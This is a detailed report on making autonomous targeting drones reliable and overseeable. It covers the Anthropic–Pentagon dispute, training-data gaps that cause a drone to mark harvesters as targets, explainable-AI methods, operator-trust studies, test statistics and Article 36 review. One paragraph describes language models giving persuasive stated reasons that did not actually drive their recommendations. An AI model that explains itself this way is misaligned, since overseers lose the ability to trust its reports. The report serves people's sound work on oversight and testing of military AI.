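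In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the most advanced AI models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He acknowledged that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei also acknowledged that a private company could not keep deciding these questions in the long term and that Congress would have to set the limits.

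The government's case was mainly about who decides how the military uses a supplier's software. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Joel Thayer of AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its plans at the time, though intentions can change during a contract.

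On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. The D.C. Circuit appeals court later called the company's refusal the "impetus" for this decision. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the results so far conflict. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in March. On 27 August the judge ruled one designation unlawful, calling it arbitrary and retaliation that violated the First Amendment, according to Isenberg (2026), in *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the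 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so.

The courts are deciding whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, not whether an AI model is reliable enough to choose targets. The government has the stronger argument about who should make the rules, because a limit in one company's contract no longer applies when the military changes supplier. But a buyer should want warnings like Anthropic's about reliability. Although Claude is a large general-purpose model and the hypothetical drone uses a small image classifier, the buyer of either needs to know where it fails.

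A ministry can insist on "any lawful use" of the software and still require the supplier to state in writing which capabilities have not been demonstrated. This informs commanders without restricting the military. However, a supplier that saw Anthropic lose its contracts may be less frank in its statement.

### How a gap in the pictures becomes an attack

Training on unrepresentative data can produce a system that consistently misidentifies targets, according to Just Security. In the harvester example, suppose the supplier has 24,000 labelled pictures from 60 flights, all taken between April and June, before the harvest. Because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, the pictures may show only a few hundred different vehicles. Engineers should set whole flights aside for testing. If they split the frames at random, near-copies of the training pictures end up in the test and make the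 software look better than it is.

In these training pictures, only tanks and self-propelled guns have a long tube sticking out of a large, dusty body, so the program learns to associate that shape with the label "armoured vehicle". A combine harvester has a long pipe for unloading grain, and some models run on tracks. When the drone encounters one in August, the program gives it a score of 0.91 for "armoured vehicle".

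Suppose 20 of the 500 civilian vehicles on the drone's route are harvesters, and the software wrongly marks 60% of them. That makes 12 harvesters, plus about 10 of the other 480 vehicles at the usual 2% rate. The number of false marks has more than doubled, to about 22. With 9.5 correct marks, roughly seven marks in ten are now wrong, though the supplier's test report still lists the share of civilian vehicles wrongly marked as 2%.

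**Class balance.** The proportion of each kind of vehicle in the training pictures also affects the network's scores. On a road with 10 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones, software that never reported an armoured vehicle would classify 98% of vehicles correctly. To stop the network from learning to do this, engineers often train it on about the same number of pictures of each kind. Its scores are then calibrated for roads where half the vehicles are armoured.

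The correction is simple if there are only two labels and the scores are accurate for the training mix. A score of 0.91 then means odds of 0.91 to 0.09, or about 10 to 1, that the vehicle is armoured. On this road, civilian vehicles are 50 times as common as armoured ones, so the odds fall to 10 to 50, a probability of about 17%. About half of the drone's marks on the road are right, but the probability is lower for this vehicle because its score only just passed the threshold of 0.9.

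Engineers can also give some mistakes more weight during training. If labelling a civilian vehicle as armoured counts ten times as much as missing a tank, the effect is much the same as raising the threshold. Choosing this weight is a judgement about lives, so the official who set the requirements should make it, with legal advice.

Engineers can use computer-generated pictures to help fill the gap, and developers seem to have used virtual reality to train the Zaporizhzhia drone. An engineer can generate thousands of pictures of harvesters from every angle, in fog or at dusk, and the software labels each one correctly. But if all the harvester pictures are computer-generated and all the tank pictures are real, the network may learn to identify harvesters by the smooth texture of the artificial pictures and still mark a real harvester as armoured. Engineers can reduce this risk by generating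 pictures of both kinds of vehicle, but they still need real pictures of harvesters to check the result.

Retraining a network on new pictures can fix one error and create another. A network that has learned to ignore long tubes on harvesters may start to miss tanks, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. Using the drone's own labels as training data is worse. If the drone attacked a harvester it had mistaken for an armoured vehicle, the last frame before the attack would be added to the collection with the wrong label, and the next version would make the same mistake with more confidence. Someone with evidence of what the drone actually hit should check each label first.

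### Who decides what the labels mean

The people who label the pictures need written instructions, and those instructions settle questions that look technical but are partly legal. If a labeller sees an armoured ambulance with mud over its red cross and can choose only "armoured vehicle", "civilian vehicle" or "other", the natural choice is the first, and the software will learn to mark a protected vehicle as a target. Just Security warns that without legal advisers at this stage, technical design choices end up settling important questions of legal compliance.

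A lawyer might ask for separate labels for medical vehicles and for wrecks, which civilians may be sheltering behind, and a label for pictures in which nobody can identify the object. A new label helps only if the difference is visible in the camera's images. If it isn't, the lawyer knows that the commander must keep the drone away from medical units.

Operators know what vehicles look like in the field because they have seen tanks under nets, tanks with metal cages welded over them, wooden decoys, and tractors towing guns. They can also tell the engineers which labels they could check on a small screen in ten seconds. A label that distinguishes two models of tank may suit an intelligence officer but distract an operator who only needs to know whether the vehicle is a tank.

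Two people should label each difficult picture independently. If they often disagree about ambulances, probably either the instructions are unclear or the pictures do not show enough to identify one. In either case, the software's score for an ambulance deserves little trust.

### The dataset record and the model record

Civilian companies often write a datasheet for a set of training images and a model card for the software trained on it. A ministry can require both in the contract. The entries below are examples for the hypothetical drone.

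| Record | What it should contain | Example entry | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Source, place and season of the pictures | 24,000 pictures, 60 flights, April to June, two regions | Testers |
| Dataset | Number of different vehicles of each kind, and known gaps | No harvesters; 4 ambulances; no snow | Testers, lawyers, commander's staff |
| Dataset | Labelling instructions and disagreements | Labellers disagreed on 30% of ambulance pictures | Lawyers, operators |
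| Dataset | Share of synthetic pictures | None | Testers |
| Model | Version, and the dataset version behind it | Model 3.2, dataset 7 | Investigators |
| Model | Threshold, weighting of errors, and who chose them | 0.9; false alarms count ten times; signed by the sponsor | Lawyers, investigators |
| Model | Results for each condition and kind of vehicle | 2% false alarms on cars, vans and lorries; farm machinery not tested | Commander's staff, lawyers |
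| Model | Intended and excluded uses | Not for farmland during harvest | Commander |
| Model | Changes since the last version | 5,000 new pictures of the same vehicles | Testers, lawyers |

The most useful entries record what the training pictures lack, and they are also the hardest to write. The supplier can count the vehicles in its pictures, but it may not think to mention that harvesters are missing if nobody on its staff has worked in farming country. The ministry can give the supplier a list of everything its officers expect to find where they plan to use the drone, and require it to state how many examples of each item the pictures contain, even if there are none. An officer who knows the region would include harvesters without knowing anything about neural networks.

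## Making the drone's decisions understandable to people

An inventory of the training pictures can show that they include no harvesters, but it can't show what the network learned from them. Researchers have developed several methods for finding that out, known as explainable AI. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes the explanations these methods give after an output from a transparent display, which lets the operator follow what the system is doing at the time. Puscas writes that the display is arguably more valuable during an operation, while explanations can improve reviews and people's understanding of the system when there is time for them.

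### A tractor in a ploughed field

Suppose the invented drone flies over a ploughed field and finds a farm tractor that runs on tracks instead of wheels. The network outputs 4.2 for "armoured vehicle", 1.5 for "civilian vehicle" and 0.2 for "other", which give scores of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The "armoured vehicle" score is above the threshold of 0.9, so the drone marks the tractor as a target.

Suppose also that the network has learned to respond to churned ground, and that the soil around the tractor affects its "armoured vehicle" score more than its tracks do. On grass, the same tractor would score 0.54. The operator knows none of this and has ten seconds to decide whether to stop the attack.

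### Heat maps, examples, altered pictures and concepts

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a label. The simplest way to make one is to cover small patches with grey, one at a time, and record how far the label's score falls. Grad-CAM, a popular and faster method, uses grids of numbers inside the network. Each grid *A*ₖ records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. The software gives each grid a weight αₖ, the average rate at which the "armoured vehicle" score rises as the values in that grid rise. It then calculates max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ) for each grid square and colours the squares with the highest results red.

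These grids are so coarse that if seven squares span a picture 200 pixels wide, each covers nearly 30 pixels, and the red patch would include both the tractor's tracks and the soil beneath them. The operator would probably conclude that the drone had recognised the tracks, since tanks have them too. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) notes that heat maps show where a network finds its evidence but not how it uses that evidence. A tester who looked at maps for several hundred pictures might notice that the red patch repeatedly included the ground.

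**Similar training examples.** Just before it calculates the labels, the network reduces each picture to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Software can search for the training pictures with the closest lists and show them beside the new picture. For the tractor, it would find three tanks in muddy fields. A hurried operator might take them as confirmation, but a tester would see that the tanks have little in common with the tractor apart from the mud, and that no tractor is among the matches. The method is limited because the software always finds a closest picture, however poor the match, and doesn't show how the two pictures are alike.

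A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the picture that would alter the label. The software looks for the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold, but in a neural network this is often a faint pattern of pixels, invisible to people. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. People want to know whether brighter clothing would have helped, but the system's inputs are pixels, and changing them can lead to false conclusions about clothing.

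For the tractor, a useful counterfactual would be "on grass, the score would be 0.54", because it identifies the cause. But the score might also fall if the tractor were red, half the size, or facing the other way, so someone has to decide which change to show. Druce and colleagues compare this to asking why some flowers died. The gardener didn't water them, but neither did the Queen of England, and software cannot easily determine that only the gardener is relevant. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six kinds of explanation with 286 participants, and counterfactuals still did well.

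**Concepts.** Engineers can also test whether the network responds to a concept that people have a word for, such as "churned soil". They collect pictures with and without churned soil and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. Then they shift the network's numbers for the tractor slightly in that direction and see whether the "armoured vehicle" score rises. If the same shift raises the score for most of the civilian vehicles in the test pictures, the engineers have found a problem with the whole classifier.

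Alternatively, engineers can design the network to score visible parts before it chooses a label. The operator might then see "tracks 0.95, turret 0.08, gun 0.10" next to the tractor, and could reasonably object that a tank should have a turret. Of these explanations, this is the easiest to check against the video in ten seconds. However, it covers only the parts the engineers thought of, and the score for "tracks" may itself depend on the mud.

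### Confidence, warnings and readable rules

Engineers can calibrate the scores on test pictures, so that about 80% of the pictures with an "armoured vehicle" score near 0.8 do show one. They often do this by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before turning them into scores, choosing the *T* that best fits the test pictures. With *T* = 2, the tractor's score drops from 0.92 to 0.72.

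Lowering the tractor's score below 0.9 may not prevent the mistake, because many tanks would drop below 0.9 too, and the engineers would probably lower the threshold until the drone detected them again. The tractor could then be back above the threshold. Calibration makes the scores more accurate on average, but it doesn't improve the network's ability to distinguish tractors from tanks. Scores that are accurate over all the test pictures can also be far too high for a rare vehicle.

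Puscas doubts that even a good percentage would help an operator much. If the screen shows an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the remaining 13% means. The drone's score is less useful for that decision because it concerns only the object's label, not whether the object is a legitimate target. The 286-person comparison also found that confidence scores worked poorly as explanations.

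An out-of-range warning alerts the operator when a picture resembles nothing in the training data. The software compares the numbers the classifier computes for the new picture with those for the training pictures, and it issues the warning if the distance between them exceeds a limit. Engineers might set the limit so that 5% of ordinary pictures trigger a false warning. Operators need this warning because target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that no training set fully captures, according to *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). The paper studies displays that would show soldiers a threat assessment together with the algorithm's uncertainty. For radar images, *Uncertainty Exploration* (2023) adds a map of the features that the detector is unsure about.

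The tractor might not trigger the warning. The muddy field makes the picture similar to the network's training images, so the distance could be well within the limit. A warning is a good reason to stop an attack, but operators shouldn't rely on its absence when deciding whether to continue.

Engineers can make the rest of the drone's software much easier to read than the classifier. A behaviour tree is a branching plan of checks and actions that the drone runs through many times a second. For the tractor, the operator's station could list the result of each check:

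- the vehicle is inside the search area: yes;
- the time is within the permitted hours: yes;
- the position error is below 50 metres: yes;
- the label is "armoured vehicle" and the score is above 0.9: yes;
- the link is working and the operator has not aborted: yes.

This list shows exactly why the drone selected the tractor, because these are the rules the drone ran. It traces the mistake to the label in the fourth line but does not show the reason for that label. An investigator would see at once that the drone had stayed in its area.

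Developers sometimes train a simple decision tree to imitate a drone's image classifier, because people can read the tree more easily than the neural network. David Gunning, who then managed the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, described this approach to AFCEA, a military communications association, and cautioned that the tree may not reproduce the network's exact algorithm. If the tree agrees with the network on 97 pictures out of 100, the picture that needs explaining, such as one of a tractor, could be among the three on which they disagree.

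### Persuasive and faithful explanations

An explanation is persuasive if people believe it, and faithful if it correctly identifies what produced the output. "The drone recognised the tracks" is persuasive because a soldier would look for tracks too. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that people tend to assume an AI decides the way they do.

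A tester can check whether the explanation is faithful by changing only the supposed cause. Painting over the tractor's tracks lowers the score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while replacing the soil with grass lowers it to 0.54. The network was therefore responding mainly to the soil. The operator inferred the wrong reason from the red patch, even though it was in roughly the right place.

One picture could be a fluke, so the tester repeats the experiment on 1,000 pictures, covering the highlighted area in each and then a random area of the same size. A simple measure of faithfulness is

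*F* = average fall in score with the highlighted area covered − average fall with a random area covered.

If the falls are 0.30 and 0.04, *F* is 0.26 and the maps highlight something important, but if they are 0.05 and 0.04, *F* is only 0.01 and the maps are hardly better than chance. The score may also fall simply because a picture with a grey hole in it looks odd. Testers can reduce this problem by filling the hole in several ways, for example with blur, grass or tarmac, and checking that the results agree.

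Engineers can also test an explanation method by training a copy of the network on pictures in which every armoured vehicle comes with a small white square in the corner. The copy will probably learn to rely on the square, so a method that highlights the turret instead has failed. A quicker check is to scramble the network's parameters. If the method's heat map looks much the same afterwards, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

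Military buyers should ask for such tests, because users are unlikely to notice a bad explanation on their own. Müller describes a study in which people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted heat maps. In another study, well-placed heat maps made people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Faithfulness alone is not enough, since a full list of the network's parameters is faithful but doesn't help people understand a decision.

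Language models can also give reasons that did not determine their recommendations. Suppose a commander's staff use one to plan the drone's flight, and it recommends the northern valley "to avoid the school in the south". That reason may be sensible even if the model chose the northern valley because it came first in the list of options. To check, the staff can move the school to the northern valley in the model's instructions, change nothing else and ask again. If the model still recommends the north but gives a different reason, the school probably did not determine its choice.

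A fluent explanation can also do harm because it is convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on AI predictions without meaningfully improving the accuracy of people's decisions. Persuasive explanations made decision times longer and more variable, and fewer of the people who read them outperformed the AI alone.

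### Do explanations help people catch errors?

DARPA's programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was an early large attempt to find out whether explanations help people use AI. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that it involved about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but they improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse.

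Druce and colleagues produced one of the programme's clearer successes. They asked experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II to defend a base, with the option of letting an AI control half the soldiers. Players understood the AI better and scored higher after studying explanations of its behaviour. The team found no significant improvement without the explanations. However, the players had about an hour to study replays, which is much more like training before a mission than having ten seconds in front of a screen.

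The evidence on heat maps is mixed. Of the 47 studies in Müller's review that compared heat maps with no explanation, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% some harm and 70.2% no effect in at least one respect. These figures overlap because one study can have several results. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, which do not measure the size of the effects. The differences between tasks are more informative. Heat maps worked best when people were looking for a bias in the AI, such as reliance on the background. They rarely helped people, even specialists in that kind of image, decide what was in a picture. However, most participants were laypeople, and only 8.8% of the studies used experts in the relevant field.

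An operator looking at the tractor has to decide what a picture shows. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) tested a close military equivalent, in which sonar operators used a mine-recognition program to classify objects on the seabed. Heat maps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, although half of the operators saw some use in the maps.

People can also understand an AI better in general and still miss its mistakes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that heat maps helped people predict a classifier's output. But when the classifier wrongly reported an object, as the drone does with the tractor, people predicted the error only 46.9% of the time, and when it missed an object that was there, only 36.7%. Both rates are worse than guessing. Folke and colleagues had better results on pictures that fool classifiers.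 Heat maps helped people catch errors more than examples did, though both helped, and the benefit of seeing both was not the sum of the two.

Newer studies try to separate justified trust from blind trust. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which examines how drone operators respond to explained warnings of cyberattacks, records each person's answer before and after the AI's advice. This gives two measures:

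- relative AI reliance: how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right;
- relative self-reliance: how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

An operator who correctly identifies a tractor needs to trust that judgement when the drone labels it "armoured vehicle, 0.92". An explanation that makes operators more likely to accept the drone's correct labels but less likely to reject its wrong ones could improve the average result and still get the tractor driver killed.

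The most direct recent evidence comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which 240 participants received advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. Written explanations made people follow the advice more. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The override rate with explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so explanations may have a modest benefit or do moderate harm when the advice is wrong.

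The drone wrongly marks about 10 civilian vehicles on the busy road. Operators who did as well as the participants would save 4 of them without explanations and slightly fewer with explanations. This is only an illustration, because the participants were not soldiers choosing targets, but explanations would have to help operators save far more vehicles to count as a safeguard.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that written explanations helped people use AI advice better, but that time pressure made them less accurate and worse at judging when to rely on it. People under time pressure took about 20 seconds per task instead of 30, and the drone's operator has only about 10.

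Soldiers may also trust an algorithm too little. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. Explanations reduced this distrust and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. Reducing distrust is good when the recommendation is right, but in the tractor's case, distrust would have saved the driver.

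### Explaining each decision or proving reliability

One reason to explain each of a drone's decisions is that average test results don't show whether a particular decision is right. A 2% false alarm rate is an average over thousands of vehicles, but the legal duty to verify the target applies to each one. A classifier can also get good test results for bad reasons. Druce and colleagues trained an AI to play the video game Amidar, and it finished most or all of the first level with what looked like clever dodges. When their software failed to produce sensible explanations for the AI's moves, they first suspected the software. But when they removed the enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the AI's scores collapsed, because it had memorised good moves for familiar situations.

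On the other side, soldiers already rely on fuses and guidance kits they could not explain, because testers have established when these work. The tractor driver would have been safer if testers had included tracked tractors in their trials, or if the commander had known these were left out. Neither would have required the drone to explain anything. Puscas also worries that if a system were fully explainable, responsibility for every error might fall on the operator who had seen the explanation.

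Soldiers seem to pay attention to whether an adviser has been tested. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians of similar age and education had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they took to be an algorithm or a human analyst, and were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. For civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

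Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to a description that, in the experiment, was unrelated to accuracy. Like a heat map, a claim of reliability can persuade people without informing them, unless someone independent has checked it and the tests covered the conditions the drone faces that day.

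Tested reliability should therefore weigh more than explanations in the decision to launch, provided the commander also knows what hasn't been tested. Over farmland, a drone that has passed tests on tractors and harvesters is less dangerous than one that has never flown there, even if only the untested drone can explain its decisions. Explanations matter most earlier, during testing, because they can reveal weaknesses that testers hadn't thought to test for. If a heat map keeps spreading onto the mud, for example, testers have a reason to photograph tractors in ploughed fields. If a treaty or contract demanded only that outputs be "explainable", a manufacturer could add a heat map to the operator's screen and claim to have complied.

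### What each person has time to use

| Person | Time available | Useful information | In the tractor's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | Live picture with the target outlined, the visible parts that the software found, an out-of-range warning | "Tracks, but no turret or gun" |
| Commander | Hours | Tested limits and known gaps, on a page or two | "Never tested on tracked farm vehicles" |
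| Tester | Weeks | Heat maps and concept tests over many pictures, altered pictures, faithfulness tests | "The score falls when grass replaces soil" |
| Investigator | Weeks or months | The results of each rule, the same software and picture, the closest training examples | "Every rule worked, but the label was wrong" |

The longer an operator needs to read an explanation, the farther away the drone must be when it selects its target. If the operator needed another three seconds to interpret a heat map, the drone would have to select its target from 511 metres away instead of 421. At the greater distance, the picture is smaller and a tractor is harder to recognise. Puscas also warns that explanations can add to an operator's workload in intense combat.

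The screen may be more useful for helping operators notice things than for helping them understand the network. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a system that tracked where 25 military students were looking during a simulated drone mission and pointed out changes they had missed. The students did better with these cues. In the tractor case, a similar cue might point the operator to the plough behind the tractor, but the software would have to recognise a plough, and the invented drone has no label for one.

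Operators can still benefit from the slower methods during training. In an hour with replays, like the one the StarCraft players had, they could see the drone mark tractors as targets in mud but ignore the same tractors on grass. Later, with ten seconds to decide, they would already be suspicious of any target in a ploughed field.

An investigator can use every method in the table, and can repeat the faithfulness test on the picture that led to the attack. Running the same version of the software on that picture should reproduce the score of 0.92, and replacing the soil in the picture should reveal the cause. This works only if the ministry has kept both the picture and that version of the software, because a retrained classifier is a different network from the one that selected the tractor.

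## Testing the drone and reviewing its legality

Retraining a drone's classifier produces a different network, so test results apply only to the version tested. They also apply only to the conditions testers chose, and soldiers will use the drone in other conditions too. Testers have to predict how it will behave there from the limited evidence they can collect, and lawyers have to use that evidence to decide whether a state could lawfully use the weapon.

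Militaries usually distinguish two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the drone meets its specification. In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use it try it in conditions as close to war as testers can arrange. No single method provides enough evidence, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), so test teams combine several.

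### From single parts to trials with operators

Testers first check the drone's parts separately. They run the classifier on labelled pictures and count its mistakes, measure how far the navigation drifts, and time how long the radio takes to detect a lost signal. These tests are inexpensive, and a computer can rerun the classifier test overnight for each new version.

The picture test is of little use if the developers have already seen the pictures. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, testers share one set of test data with developers and withhold another. The withheld set has to represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. For the invented drone, a tester could include the combine harvesters in this set. Testers also need to keep adding pictures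 to it, because developers learn a little about the set from every result they receive.

Testers should examine the exact network file that engineers will install on the drone. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same pictures can produce networks that make different mistakes. Engineers may also compress a network to fit the drone's small computer, which can change its output. A good test result for one component doesn't show that the whole drone works. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

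In simulation, the drone's software flies over a computer-generated landscape. Testers need simulation because an autonomous system could encounter billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, by the Department of Defense's estimate. If thirteen factors, such as light, soil and vehicle type, each have five settings, there are 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen runs can still cover every pair of settings. These runs would include a tracked tractor on churned soil if the testers had listed tracked tractors as a vehicle type. They could miss an error that occurs only when three settings combine, such as the same tractor on the same soil at dusk.

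Simulation is also the safest way to test dangerous events, such as a child running towards a tank during the drone's dive. But the simulated world contains only what programmers put into it, so testers have to repeat some of the scenes in real flights and compare the results. If the drone marks 2% of simulated lorries and 5% of real ones, running more simulations won't fix the discrepancy.

On a test range, the real drone flies over real vehicles. Testers can jam its radio, hide tanks under nets and set out wooden decoys. They find out whether the drone stays inside its area, breaks off when the link fails and starts to turn away within the required 0.7 seconds. But a range may have only a few dozen vehicles, often the same ones every day, and the testers who play the enemy can only use tricks they have thought of.

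Trials with operators show whether people can oversee the drone effectively. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. For the supervised version of the drone, testers could mix wrongly marked vehicles into long, dull flights and count how many attacks the operators stop. If they stop 15 out of 20, or 75%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91% because there are so few cases. Operators who know they are in a test probably also watch more closely than soldiers at the end of a night shift.

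### How many clean trials are enough

Some failures are so serious that testers want to see none at all. Suppose the drone must ignore the abort control in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Testers press it *n* times, and the drone turns away every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

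(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a drone completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failure-free trials, the testers can say only that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 failure-free trials, or about 4,700 in all if the drone fails once.

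With one attempt per 40-minute flight, 3,000 trials take 2,000 hours in the air. Testers could make ten attempts on each flight and finish in 200 hours, but those ten attempts would share an aircraft, a battery and the weather, so one loose connector could spoil them all. In the worst case, the 300 flights count as only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1% again.

The formula also assumes that the drone will fail as often in use as it did in tests, which is rarely true on a battlefield. The seasons change, units move to new ground, and the enemy looks for conditions in which the drone fails. If the enemy finds a jamming signal that blocks the abort command, it will use that signal as often as it can, and three thousand failure-free trials that didn't include the signal are no evidence of how the drone will respond to it.

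The classifier has the same problem. A much better version might be tested on 3,000 civilian vehicles in June without falsely marking any. If 4% of civilian vehicles in August are harvesters, and the software marks 60% of them, its false alarm rate that month is at least 2.4%, which is 24 times the limit the testers established. Their arithmetic was correct for June traffic, and testing another 3,000 vehicles in June would not have revealed the mistake. They would have done better to spend some of the testing money on a few days of testing with harvesters at a farm.

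### Why half the alerts can be wrong

Testers have to work out the share of wrong alerts for each kind of place where soldiers may use the drone, because that share depends on the traffic.

Suppose 1 in 50 vehicles in the search area is military, and all the military vehicles are armoured. Out of 1,000 vehicles, 20 are military and 980 are civilian. The drone correctly marks 95% of the military vehicles, which is 19, and wrongly marks 2% of the civilian ones, which is about 20. So 19 of its 39 alerts are right, or about half.

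Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. Recall stays at 95% as long as the tanks look like those in the tests. The next table shows how far the same software's precision falls as military vehicles become rarer.

| Military share of vehicles | Correct alerts per 1,000 vehicles | Wrong alerts per 1,000 vehicles | Precision |
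|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 1 in 50 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 20 | 19% |

A supplier that tested the drone on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles could honestly report a precision of 98%. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the software labels correctly, can mislead even more. Where 1 vehicle in 50 is military, the drone's accuracy is 97.9%, while software that never marks a vehicle as military would reach 98%.

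To make nine in ten alerts correct on that road, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.2% without missing more tanks. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to try the drone on about 1,500 different civilian vehicles and get no false alarms.

### What a test report must disclose

The Department of Defense's manual requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall. That is a reasonable start, but a commander could still misread all three. Testers should disclose at least the following:

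- the exact software version, camera and aircraft they tested, and whether they work for the maker;
- how many different vehicles, places and days each rate is based on, and how uncertain it is (20 false marks on 1,000 civilian vehicles fit a true rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%);
- separate results for each kind of vehicle and each condition, with a warning where there were too few trials to judge;
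- the precision to expect in several mixes of traffic;
- all failures, including those on flights that the testers cut short or left out of the count;
- which results come from simulation, and how closely the simulation matched real flights;
- how many wrong alerts the operators caught, and how much time they had;
- the conditions that nobody tested.

The official who releases the drone for military use should turn the untested conditions into operating limits, such as "daylight only", "no snow" and "not over farmland during harvest". A commander can set tighter limits for a particular mission, but should not exceed the official's limits without new tests. The limits cover only the conditions that someone has listed, so if nobody thinks of harvesters during testing, the official will not exclude them at release.

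### What lawyers review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't specify who should carry out the review, what evidence they need or whether they must publish the result.

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether a treaty bans this type of weapon and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. The hypothetical drone raises little difficulty on either question, since armies have used similar warheads against vehicles for decades. Lawyers then ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a particular military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

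Lawyers can answer that for a rifle mostly from its design, because the bullet goes roughly where the soldier points it. The answer for the drone depends on where people use it. With the same aircraft and software, nearly every alert may be right in an evacuated valley, while four in five are wrong on a road where 1 vehicle in 200 is military. An unsupervised attack on that road would be very hard to defend. Lawyers therefore have to review the drone together with a description of its intended use and performance data from similar conditions.

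International law does not set an acceptable false alarm rate, so lawyers can't compare the 2% with a legal limit. They can refuse approval if the data do not cover the intended use, or approve the drone with conditions. For example, they might approve only the supervised version, and only for areas where the commander has recent evidence of very little civilian traffic.

A state must review a weapon's normal or expected use, but it need not foresee every possible misuse. How officials describe that use therefore matters a good deal. For example, "open country" also covers wheat fields at harvest, where people may be working. Even a careful review does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because that depends on facts that nobody knows until the day of the attack.

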